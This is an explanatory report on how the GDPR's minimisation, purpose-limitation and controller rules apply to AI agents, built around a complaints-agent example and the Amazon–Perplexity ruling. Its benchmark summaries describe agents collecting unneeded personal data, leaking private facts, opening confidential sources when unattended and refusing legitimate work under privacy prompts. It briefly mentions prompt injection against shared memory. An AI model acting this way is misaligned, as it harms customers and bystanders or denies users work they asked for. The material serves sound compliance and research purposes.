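On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under that law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The technical basis for this, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), is that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. The agent takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and said that the law applies to persons.

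The court considered who accessed the site rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. It did not decide that a user's permission outweighs a site's refusal, and it limited the ruling to hacking law and the facts before it. Cooley notes that the result could change if an agent had more autonomy, or if its developer's servers communicated directly with the website. Courts could therefore treat two agents differently because of where their software runs, even if both do the same shopping for the same customer.

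The ruling may also move the legal risk from developers to users. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges worried about exposing users to criminal liability for using agents. In comments below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He says people can't reasonably check the terms of every site they visit, but also that Amazon had stated its refusal clearly and that sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

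Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September 2026, it blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and told users that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also alleged that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. If the court relied on a wrong description of how Comet works, its reasoning may no longer hold.

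The ruling would do little to help the company with the complaints agent. Suppose the agent logs in to the parcel carrier's website with the company's account, and the carrier's terms forbid agents. The company is the user, so it cannot argue that somebody else accessed the site, and it has probably accepted the carrier's terms. It should ask the carrier for permission, or for a connection intended for software. That permission would cover only the agent's access to the site. The delivery record contains the name and signature of the neighbour who took in the parcel, and neither company can consent to the use of that data on the neighbour's behalf.

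## Data minimisation and how much an agent may see

To settle the complaint about the lamp, the agent may need the carrier's delivery date, but the delivery record also shows the neighbour's name and signature. Under the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, the company has to consider whether the agent needs those details, even if it has permission to open the record and keeps it confidential.

### The legal test

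Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The UK version, which the ICO quotes, has the same wording. For the complaints agent, the test has these parts:

- Adequate: the agent has enough data for the purpose. If it rejects a complaint after reading half of the customer's email, it has used too little.
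- Relevant: the data have a real connection to the purpose. The order for the lamp does, while the customer's date of birth does not.
- Necessary: the company could not reasonably achieve the purpose with less. A delivery date may be enough without the neighbour's signature.

Researchers who measure minimisation need a more exact test. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how much data agents collect, counts an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Anything merely useful for confirmation or extra context is excluded. The legal test is probably a little less strict, since a company may have good reason to confirm a fact before it pays out money. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a workflow set the limit with a privacy reviewer or subject expert, rather than leave it to the agent.

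Article 25 also requires the controller to build this rule into the system, a duty known as data protection by design and by default. The AEPD explains that the controller must take suitable measures both when it chooses the means of processing and during the processing, considering the cost, the available technology and the risks to people. The duty covers choosing and configuring an agent. A company that connects its agent to every database and plans to restrict it after launch has probably already breached this duty.

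### Minimisation, least privilege and secrecy

The ICO compares managing an agent's access to personal data with least privilege, which limits what an agent can open. Data minimisation overlaps with least privilege but also covers what the agent does with that access.

Suppose a customer has placed 140 orders over six years, and the agent's account is allowed to open all of them. To find the order for a lamp, the agent reads all 140, including orders for a pregnancy test and a walking frame. It stays within its permissions and discloses nothing, but it has processed 139 orders that it did not need. A search for "lamp" would have avoided this.

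The agent can also collect only the minimum and still fail to keep it secret, for example if it looks up just the customer's address, which it needs, and then emails that address to a stranger.

The AEPD applies minimisation to each operation within a task as well as to the task as a whole. When an agent answers an email, for example, it needs the recipient's name to send the message but not to check the spelling, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending.

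### Whether agents make the rule harder to follow

An agent often discovers what data it needs only while it is working. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), it is hard to work out what data a plain-language request requires, and to grant minimal access before the exact needs are known, without burdening the user with questions. For example, "Sort out my broken lamp" might require only the order record, or also the warranty and an earlier repair report. A developer may therefore be tempted to give the agent access to everything in advance.

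However, an agent can start with the order and request the repair report if the customer mentions a repair. Some organisations told the ICO that people could widen access gradually as a system proves that it works correctly. Much of the work is also routine, and after a thousand complaints the company knows what a typical one requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* even describes an opportunity here, because a user's specific task gives a narrower standard than the purposes companies define for themselves. Those purposes tend to be broad, such as "improving services", which makes almost any data seem necessary.

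The ICO says organisations need a justifiable reason to give an agent information, and that the chance it might be useful later is not enough. Supporters of broad access argue that more context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results, a view the ICO has also heard. Since the law also requires data to be adequate, a company may use more if it can show that the task depends on it.

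Experiments provide only weak support for giving agents broad access to data. Among the ten agents Zhang and colleagues tested, those that completed more tasks also tended to collect more unneeded data (rank correlation 0.82). But agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed about 86% of the tasks, and they collected unneeded data in 21% and 52% of cases respectively. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of 17 open-weight models acting as personal assistants, the models that served their users most faithfully were also the least intrusive. The main gap in this evidence is that Zhang and colleagues used only tasks that an agent could complete with a known minimum of data. Open-ended work, such as planning a family's move abroad, may benefit more from context.

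Unstructured files are probably the hardest problem. A database can return a single column, but meeting minutes about faulty lamps may also mention an employee's sick leave, and the agent normally receives the whole document. The AEPD suggests cataloguing such files, labelling their contents and extracting only what the agent's task requires. This works better for delivery notes than for long email threads. Some unnecessary processing remains, because a person or program has to read the entire file to sort it.

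The AEPD argues that an agent can process less personal data than the manual work it replaces. A clerk who opens a file sees everything on the page, but software can remove details before an agent's model receives them, or use sensitive data without showing it to any employee. If a person makes the final decision, the software can also hide details that might bias them. Without such measures, however, an agent may process more personal data than a clerk would, because few clerks would read 140 orders to find one lamp, while an agent can do it in seconds.

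### The guest-list example

The AEPD illustrates minimisation with a company that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. If the list gives the name, email address and dietary requirements of 400 guests, it holds 1,200 entries. The company could check the list in several ways.

| Method | What the company receives | What the organiser learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
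| Download the list | 1,200 entries about 400 people | That somebody downloaded the list | Data on 399 people that the company has to protect and delete |
| Ask the organiser | Yes or no | That the company is asking about this employee | The organiser has to answer, or provide a service that does |
| Use a zero-knowledge proof | Proof that the employee is a guest | Nothing about the check | The organiser and the employee need special software |

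An agent with a file-reading tool can most easily answer a question about one person by downloading the whole list of 400. But the other 399 people have nothing to do with the question, and their dietary requirements may reveal an illness or a religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an event organiser could give every guest a digital token at registration. A guest's phone would later prove to the agent that it holds a valid token for the event, without sending the token, a name or any part of the guest list. A guest could still lend the token to a colleague unless the system ties it to one person.

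For an ordinary event, asking the organiser is probably best, since the proof takes a lot of work to protect one name the organiser already has. The proof makes more sense if the question is sensitive, such as whether somebody belongs to a patients' group. The AEPD does not specify whether a person or an agent carries out the check, because in both cases minimisation depends on the design of the process and the instructions.

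Yes-or-no answers protect the list only if the company limits how many questions an agent can ask. An agent that could try any number of names might reconstruct much of the list.

### Technical measures and their costs

Field-level queries let an agent request particular items instead of a whole record. In one medical case in *PrivacyPeek*, the agent needs a patient's glucose and HbA1c laboratory values. It can first look at a directory that lists the field names without their contents, then request only those two fields. Requesting all fields would also give it the patient's national identity number and home address.

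A company can remove the option for agents to request everything. Its developers then have to decide which fields each task needs and update the list when the database changes. The agent may also need several queries instead of one. *AskWearables* (2026) applies a related idea to data from wearable devices, using software to compute the minimum context an agent needs. To assess how well somebody slept this week, an agent may need only an average, which a simple program can calculate from thousands of readings.

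Filters check data passing between components. They can change the content, whereas information-flow labels allow or block a transfer. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a filter that rewrites an agent's requests to outside tools. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent includes the centre's name and full address in its request to a weather service, which reveals that the user may have cancer. The filter recognises the sensitive items, determines that the weather service needs only a city, and shortens the location to "New York, NY".

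The filter also gives each request a privacy cost, which is the sum of S × E × N over all sensitive items. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside service without a data protection contract. N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. The centre's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each, so the original request scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The rewritten request scores 0, because the service needs the city. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the weights do not measure actual harm.

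The filter's median delay is under two milliseconds, so its errors matter more than its speed. Its basic version found only 43% to 70% of sensitive items, depending on the category. A component for recognising names raised the rate for direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, from about 44% to 74%, but increased the delay by 26 milliseconds. The filter can also remove information that a tool needs.

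A filter on outgoing requests leaves another gap, because the model has already seen the data. If the complaints company uses an outside model service, it also needs to filter the data before it reaches the model. *Minim* (2026) takes this approach for agents that read web pages. It runs locally and scores how sensitive each page element is, and how necessary it is to the task, before the agent sees it.

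Pseudonyms replace names with codes. For example, software could replace the name and address in a customer's complaint with "customer 7" before sending it to the model, while a separate program keeps the key and puts the details back into the model's reply. The model service can then help with the complaint without learning who made it. The AEPD also recommends single-use tokens for employees who work with an agent, so that outside services cannot build profiles of them.

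The company has to protect the key, and an error in the key could send a reply to the wrong customer. The data remain personal data for the company because it can reverse the codes. A text can also identify somebody without naming them, for instance by mentioning a rare illness and a small village.

Per-task limits restrict how much data an agent can collect, even if it misjudges what it needs. The AEPD advises controlling which tools an agent may use, how often it may access data and what its queries may contain. For the complaints agent, the software could allow ten queries per case, as well as limiting the agent to one customer's records. Unusual cases, such as a customer with two accounts, would exceed these limits, so an employee would have to extend them. If the limits are too tight, the agent may decide a complaint without enough data.

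### What experiments have found

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova et al., 2025) tested whether agents reveal irrelevant private facts when they write on websites. Its 246 tasks used working copies of a shopping site, the discussion site Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. Each task came with a text, such as a chat or an email, that mixed useful information with something private. In one case, the agent had to approve a code change, but the conversation also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent disclosed the absence in its comment approving the change.

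Agents based on six models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic leaked private facts in about 10% to 46% of tasks. Instructions with examples of careful behaviour reduced the leak rate to between 6% and 18%, but task completion fell by about two to six percentage points, mostly because agents refused legitimate work. Filtering the text beforehand with another model gave unsatisfactory results.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also found that a model's answers about privacy do not reliably predict its behaviour. GPT-4o mini answered appropriately 89% of the time when they asked whether it could share the private facts, but it avoided leaks 54% of the time when it carried out the tasks.

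*AgentDAM* examined what agents write, so it would not count 139 unnecessary orders that an agent read but did not repeat. Zhang and colleagues studied what agents collect, using 1,182 cases with fictional records from areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support, and no attacker. All ten agents collected unneeded personal data, in 7% to 52% of cases. The agent with the lowest rate used a small Llama model and completed only 54% of its tasks, so it was not necessarily more careful. Confidentiality warnings inside the data did not reliably help. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, five agents disclosed protected facts more often if the data contained such a warning.

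*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents choose between sources that contain the same fact. To book a ride from an airport, for example, an agent could ask the user for the arrival terminal, look at a public flight page or open the user's travel account, which also contains passport details. Across 55 such tasks and five open-weight models, agents opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. When the user was unavailable, the figure rose to 45%, although the public source was still sufficient. The most careful model went from 10% to 42%, so its caution depended largely on being able to ask the user. A company that tests an agent with an employee available to answer its questions may therefore underestimate how much confidential data the agent collects when it runs unattended.

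Agents also pass on too much of what they collect. In Li and Xu's test of three older models on 20 everyday tasks, most requests to tools contained sensitive data that the tool did not need. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined longer business workflows, in which one tool may need a fact that another does not. A clinic's records system needs a patient's symptoms, but its payment system does not. Nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, and between 19 and 28 on an index of excessive disclosure, where zero is best. Leaks were most common in tickets, where agents disclosed unneeded private facts in 51% of the possible instances. The rate was 35% in messages that hand work to another team. Both usually have free-text fields, where an agent can easily copy in the whole background of a case.

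Four of these studies also tested whether privacy guidance helps.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | The agent writes an irrelevant private fact | 10–46% of tasks | 6–18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, five of the ten agents | A tool returns unneeded personal data | 11–48% of cases | 7–36% |
| Biéchy and colleagues, average | The agent opens an unneeded confidential source | 30% of runs | 15% |
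| Li and Xu | A request to a tool contains unneeded sensitive data | 81–88% of requests | 36–76% |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which set of agents is better. The type of guidance also matters. In the study by Biéchy and colleagues, a general instruction to protect privacy lowered the average only from 30% to 29%, while labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it to 23%. Combining the two lowered it to the 15% shown in the table. The labels identified the sensitive source, and the instruction gave the agents a reason to avoid it.

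Guidance still leaves the choice to the model, which is a good reason to enforce limits in software. In live tests, Li and Xu's filter reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the tools could still use the rewritten requests. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, however, neither a checklist nor a firewall closed more than a small part of the gap between the language models and a simple agent that followed fixed rules. For routine steps with known data needs, a company should consider whether it needs a language model.

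Newer models still have the problem. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents, including some based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found that they protected identifiers and passwords far better than information about people's circumstances and behaviour. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found in its pilot study that most leaked information was contextual and that simple keyword filters typically could not detect it. A filter for phone numbers and account details would not stop the complaints agent from writing "the customer's husband has moved out" in a ticket.

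A low leak rate in one of these tests is therefore only partial evidence that an agent respects minimisation. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, a complete evaluation would cover an agent's queries, memory and messages to other agents as well as its final answers. It would also measure usefulness, since an agent can avoid leaks by returning nothing. Few evaluations cover more than two or three of the aspects the survey lists.

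A company can run a smaller test on its own agent. The AEPD recommends "golden testing", which compares a system's results on prepared data with results that people have judged correct. For the complaints agent, the company could write 50 fictional complaints and plant an irrelevant private fact in each customer's file. It could then count how often those facts appear in a tool's result, a ticket or a reply, with and without an employee available to answer questions. It should also check that the agent still decides the complaints correctly, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or connects a new tool.

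## Purpose limitation and responsibility when data changes hands

An organisation cannot judge how much data its agent needs until it has decided what the data is for. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and forbids them to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation. "Specified" means the organisation decides the purpose before it collects any data. "Explicit" means it states the purpose clearly enough for others to check whether it keeps to it.

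Purpose limitation still applies when data passes to another company. The complaints agent deals with a model service, a payment provider and a parcel carrier. Each one's duties depend on whether it uses the data on behalf of the company running the agent or for its own purposes.

### The compatibility test

Purpose limitation allows some new uses of data. Under Article 6(4), an organisation may reuse data for a different purpose if the person consents or if certain kinds of EU or national law provide for it. Article 5 also treats public-interest archiving, research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. In all other cases, the organisation must weigh the factors in Article 6(4) to decide whether the new purpose is compatible.

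Suppose the customer with the broken lamp adds in the email that they have just lost their job and need the money by Friday. The agent saves this in long-term memory with the order number and the fault. The company later thinks of searching such notes for signs of a faulty batch of lamps, or consulting them when the same customer asks to pay for a sofa in instalments.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Finding a faulty batch | Deciding on instalments |
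|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both concern defects in the lamp | Weak, since a broken lamp has little to do with credit |
| Context of collection | A customer who reports a defect can expect the seller to look into it | The customer mentioned the job only to get a quick refund |
| Nature of the data | Product, date and fault | Unemployment and lack of money |
| Consequences for the person | Almost none | A refusal or a larger deposit |
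| Safeguards | The company can remove the name | The company needs the name to decide |

The GDPR gives these factors no fixed weights, so deciding whether a new use is compatible takes judgement. The search for a faulty batch is probably compatible, but the use for instalments almost certainly is not. If the company needs to know about a customer's income before it grants credit, it should ask in the credit application and explain why.

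Even when the new purpose is compatible, the company has to tell the customer about it before the further use begins, according to the AEPD. The agency also says that any processing an agent adds needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note that France's AI and digital council published with the French data protection authority, observes that an agent's autonomy can make it hard to link its new operations to the legal basis chosen at the start.

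### Purposes, goals and instructions

People often describe what an agent is "for" without separating these ideas:

- A purpose is the controller's reason for using personal data. The controller has to state it to the people concerned and is bound by it.
- A goal is the result the agent works towards, such as closing a complaint the same day.
- An instruction is anything that somebody tells the agent to do, such as checking who signed for a parcel.

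*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent so that it can choose how to reach the goal. But the agent's method can use personal data for a new purpose that nobody chose. If a company tells its agent to keep customers loyal, the agent might learn from a complaint that a customer has had a baby and send a voucher for baby clothes. The voucher may well serve the goal, but the customer wrote in to get a complaint settled, not to receive advertising.

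"Be helpful" and "complete the user's tasks" are too vague to count as purposes in law. Almost any use of data could fit either phrase, so a customer who read one in a privacy notice could not predict what the company would do. The AEPD adds that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself.

A company has to apply the compatibility test before an agent uses data for a new purpose, even if the instruction is clear and the agent can follow it exactly. For example, a manager may tell the agent to list the customers who complain most often so that the sales team can stop offering them discounts. The company would have to apply the same test before giving this job to a clerk.

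### How specific a purpose can be

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is difficult to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or for what purposes. An organisation may be tempted to define the purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* describes the pressure to do this for versatile agents, whose possible uses seem nearly endless.

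The ICO treats very broad purposes as a risk and recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of developing and using an agent, because the stages involve different data. The organisation also needs a purpose for information that the agent collects while it runs, and must keep within what people reasonably expect. The ICO warns that future agents may find new uses for information collected for another purpose, but says that the organisation's obligations stay the same. These are early views, and A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO's January 2026 report is not formal guidance.

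The AEPD starts from the activity rather than the agent. One agent can carry out operations for several activities, such as complaints, deliveries and staff travel, each with its own purpose. An organisation that brings an agent into an existing activity must review whether the activity still complies and design the agent to use data only for the stated purpose.

Neither regulator expects a purpose to list the agent's steps. For the complaints agent, "improving our services" is too broad a purpose, and "looking up order 4471" is only a step. A usable purpose would be "deciding whether to refund, replace or reject a complaint about our goods, and answering the customer". The agent can reach that decision in many ways, and a privacy officer can still tell that an advertising voucher falls outside the purpose.

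This works less well for a general assistant that handles a person's mail, shopping and travel. Its provider would have to define a purpose for each kind of task and have the software apply the right limits when a task begins, and some tasks will fit none of the defined purposes. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before high-risk processing. *Regulating AI Agents* says that this assessment works best when the organisation keeps revising it. Somebody also has to notice when a new purpose appears. The ICO warns that employees who experiment with agents in their daily work may quickly end up processing personal data in ways nobody anticipated.

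### How shared memory mixes purposes

An agent can move data from one purpose to another through its long-term memory, even if every employee follows the rules. The note about the lamp could come to affect the customer's credit like this:

1. In March, the agent settles the complaint and saves a note: "Lamp broken. Customer unemployed, needs money urgently."
2. In May, the company has the same agent handle requests to pay in instalments. It keeps the existing memory, because the agent already has useful information about many customers.
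3. In June, the customer asks to pay for a sofa in instalments. The agent searches its memory for the customer's name and finds the note.
4. The agent's software sends the note to the model along with the application. The model recommends a refusal.
5. The agent saves a new note: "Instalments refused, credit risk."

The customer may have found another job in April. An employee who reads the new note in August sees a credit risk but no mention of the lamp, and a model that reads it cannot discover that the judgement rests on an old remark in a complaint. The AEPD describes this kind of feedback, in which an agent stores content it generated and later uses it to generate more, so errors and biases can grow.

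The purpose changed in May, when the company connected a second activity to the store. The company needed to apply the compatibility test then, even though nobody there had decided to use complaints for credit decisions. No attacker was involved, and the agent's account had permission to read the memory. The refusal may also break the rules on profiling and automated decisions, which are separate from purpose limitation.

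Knowing when the memory began to affect other work would help the company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which mainly concerns the EU's AI Act, warns that memory kept across sessions can change what an agent does over time. It recommends saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals, because otherwise a provider cannot tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. The company could compare the versions from April and June and find the lamp note in both. But the saved versions also contain personal data, so they need their own limits.

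### One store or many

The AEPD describes two extreme ways to organise an agent's memory. At one extreme, an organisation keeps everything from all its activities in a single store, along with data about the employees who use the agent, and the agent picks what it needs. At the other, the organisation divides the store by processing activity, then by case, and then by each user involved in the case.

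With a common store, the agent can see the full history, including that a customer has written about the same lamp before or that a neighbour's parcel went missing in the same week. But the company loses control over what the data is used for, because the agent chooses which notes are relevant. The AEPD lists the likely results. The agent may bring in data about the same person from other activities, or pass it to outside services that have no part in that activity. When a website asks for a password, the agent may retrieve one that an employee supplied for a different purpose. Customers could also extract details about one another through prompt injection or a series of harmless-looking questions.

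If the store were fully divided, the agent that handles the sofa could never find the lamp note. But it also could not learn from earlier complaints, and it might treat a second email about the lamp as a new case and pay twice. The company can prevent double payment by making the agent check the payment records before every refund. Corrections are harder to handle. CIANum warns that separate memories can fall out of sync, which spreads outdated or contradictory information between agents. The number of stores also grows quickly. Three activities with 1,000 open cases each and two employees per case would make 6,000 stores, and a customer's new address might belong in several of them.

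Most organisations will want something in between, and the AEPD's categories suggest how to do it. The complaints company could keep its refund policy and a list of known defects in a memory that contains no personal data and that all activities share. The note about the lamp would stay in the store for that case. An employee's preference for short replies would go in the employee's own store. The agency says an organisation should be able to exclude that store from some actions, such as final decisions.

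Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French national data protection authority and the AI and Digital Council* summarizes CIANum's non-binding note, in which the French bodies recommend separating memory both by agent and by processing operation. Separating it by agent alone would not have helped the customer, because the same agent handled the lamp and the sofa.

An organisation can separate data stores physically, by strict rules in the software, or by labels that the agent uses when it searches. The AEPD leaves this choice to the controller. Labels are probably too weak for activities as different as complaints and credit, because the agent might search under the wrong label. Telling the model to ignore complaint notes is weaker still, because the notes are still in its input and it may use them anyway.

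### Who is responsible

The company is the controller for the complaints agent, but it also needs to know the role of every outside service the agent uses. The AEPD's comparison of an agent with a person doing the same job again helps identify these roles. An agent that runs entirely on the company's own computers involves no other party. The agency's other cases apply to the complaints agent as follows.

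| What happens | Role of the outside service | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exchanges only non-personal information with a service that cannot link the request to anyone | None in data protection law | A public list of the carrier's opening hours |
| The agent sends no customer data, but the service keeps a history for an identifiable employee so that it can do its job | Processor | A translation service that remembers an employee's earlier requests |
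| The agent sends personal data so that the service can do part of the company's work | Processor | The language-model service that reads the customer's email |
| The agent obtains personal data from, or sends it to, an organisation that uses the data for its own purposes | Controller | The parcel carrier that holds the delivery record |
| The company buys the complete agent as a service | Processor | A software firm that runs the complaints agent |

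A company that sends data to a processor needs a contract under Article 28 that limits the processor to the company's documented instructions. If the recipient is another controller, it is responsible for its own use of the data, but the company still needs a legal basis for sharing the data. In the AEPD's clinic example, the insurer is a separate controller whether a clerk or an agent sends the bill.

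Some services do not fit into just one row. The payment provider issues refunds on the company's behalf, but it usually must also keep records to meet its own legal duties, so it is probably a controller for at least those records.

What the agent sends to a service can also change the service's legal role. If the agent asks the translation service to translate "the lamp is broken" into German, and the service cannot link the request to anyone, the service has no role under data protection law. If the agent pastes in the whole email, including the customer's and the neighbour's names, the service becomes a processor, and the company needs a contract that it may not have. The company should either sign the contract in advance or use software to remove personal data from these requests.

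A company that buys the complete agent keeps its duties. The AEPD compares the seller to a travel agency, which should offer the same guarantees whether people or an agent answer its customers. The company must still examine the service, including its subcontractors, and document who receives the data and in what role.

Guidance from the ABI, a British professional body for investigators, says that a contract's label does not by itself settle whether an organisation is a controller, and that failing to recognise a controller as one is itself a breach. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* likewise tells organisations to look at the control and influence they can actually exercise.

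### Providers that reuse prompts for training

If the model service keeps the email about the lamp and uses it to train its next model, it is pursuing its own purpose. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by deciding on purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing.

The AEPD accepts that a provider's additional uses, such as retraining or security, may be legitimate, but expects the company to check that they are. The provider needs a legal basis for the training. The company needs to ask whether it may supply the email for that purpose, which is hard to justify under the compatibility test. A customer who wants a refund does not expect to help build a commercial product, and the neighbour does not know that the email exists. Security is easier to justify, because a provider that looks for attacks on its service is also protecting the customer's data.

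A company can avoid most of the problem with a contract that forbids training on its data. But it has to keep checking the terms, because the agency notes that internet services often change them unilaterally and sometimes change what they provide without notice. The agency suggests that an agent could monitor terms across many suppliers, which is a good use for one as long as a person reads the important changes.

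### Agents that accept terms or give consent

When the complaints agent opens the carrier's website, it may find a banner with a button to accept tracking. Clicking the button is often the quickest way to reach the delivery record. The AEPD warns that an agent could consent or enter into a contract on its user's behalf in exchange for access, by mistake, or because of an attack. It could also create a relationship between the user and a new controller.

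Accepting contract terms and consenting to the use of personal data are different acts, even if one click appears to do both. For contracts, Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body. The model law, which is only a template for national laws, makes the user of an automated system responsible for the resulting transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. This is meant to let a business rely on a deal it had no reason to doubt.

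Consent protects the individual. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires it to be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of the person's own wishes. If an agent clicks a consent banner that the employee never saw, the employee has not been informed, so the click might bind the company to the website's terms and still not be valid consent to track the employee. It is certainly not valid consent from the customer or the neighbour, who have not asked the agent to act for them.

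People can tell an agent in advance to refuse all advertising trackers, an instruction that is easy to apply anywhere. Telling it to accept whatever it needs is much more doubtful, because the person cannot know which companies will receive the data or why. The AEPD considers it legitimate for a service to seek a new relationship with a user if the user is not mistaken about who is asking and the agent cannot consent automatically without some control. The company could stop the agent at every consent request and have an employee answer. It could also use single-use tokens, which hide an employee's identity from outside services, so that an accidental consent is not tied to a particular person.

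If the company itself relies on customers' consent, a customer may withdraw it while an agent is still working with the data. The agency suggests letting people give or withdraw consent separately for different categories of data, uses and recipients. The company then has to pass any change on to every service in the chain.

### Chains of subcontractors

A model service may rent its computers from a cloud company, which may use another firm for support. Article 28 allows a processor to engage another processor only with the controller's written authorisation. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about planned changes and give it a chance to object. The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor, and it remains liable to the controller if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

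These rules depend on somebody having time to object. Suppose the company buys the complaints agent from a software firm, and the agent finds an address-checking service during a case and sends it the customer's details two seconds later. The firm has engaged a subcontractor without either it or the company knowing. Limiting the agent to an approved list of services solves this problem, because the firm can announce each addition before the agent can use it.

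A list of approved services does not show what those services do with the data. According to Reed and colleagues, a user may not learn of risks further up the chain because suppliers keep information confidential for commercial reasons or do not recognise a risk themselves, or because the risk arises only when their products work together. If the agent uses tools from other companies, the IAPP article recommends that contracts with processors require detailed logs and a way to delete data by software. A small retailer may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large cloud company, and would then have to choose another supplier or give the agent less to do.

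### Transfers to other countries

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the sender needs appropriate safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Otherwise, the transfer must fall under one of the narrow exceptions in Article 49, such as the person's explicit consent after a warning about the risks.

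Both a processor and another controller can receive a transfer, so the company has to check the recipient's location and role separately. The company cannot send emails to a model service in any country it likes just because the service is a processor. If a European service uses a subcontractor abroad, the company needs to check that transfer too.

An agent may send data to different countries for the same task. On Monday it may translate an email with a service in Ireland, and on Tuesday, because that service is slow, it may use one in a country without an adequacy decision. The second transfer may be unlawful, even though the text is the same. The AEPD also warns that software updates can start transfers nobody has reviewed. It asks companies to record the destination country, inform the people concerned, and redesign or replace the agent if the guarantees are missing.

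The IAPP article proposes that software block tools outside approved regions (geofencing) and show the privacy team the destination and legal basis of each transfer. Geofencing works as long as the company knows where a service processes the data, but companies don't always know this when subcontractors are involved. MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025) reports that G7 privacy authorities planned to work jointly on AI agents in 2026 and to assess the conditions for international transfers.

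### Whether the roles fit agents that choose for themselves

The controller is whoever decides the purposes and means of processing, so lawyers disagree about who holds that role when an agent selects its own services. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* asks whether it is the developer, which presumably designed the agent's functions and safeguards, or the organisation that deployed the agent and set the task. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Rise of the helpful machines* describes how to allocate roles for an agent's decisions as a new question under the GDPR.

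The AEPD sees much less novelty. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, its position is that the agent may carry out the operations, but the law attributes them to the organisation that deploys it and determines the purposes and essential means. Reed and colleagues support this by arguing that a company that chooses an agent able to select its own methods has already made a decision about means, so it cannot separate the agent's later actions from that decision.

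Reed and colleagues describe earlier cases in which regulators did not accept a system's autonomy as an excuse. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, which was including personal data in its answers without a legitimate basis. Four authorities held Clearview AI responsible for software that collected over three billion images of faces. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this argument.

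These cases are good evidence that an organisation cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. They are weaker evidence on how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, because OpenAI and Clearview ran systems they had developed themselves. None of the systems was an agent that chose outside services during a task.

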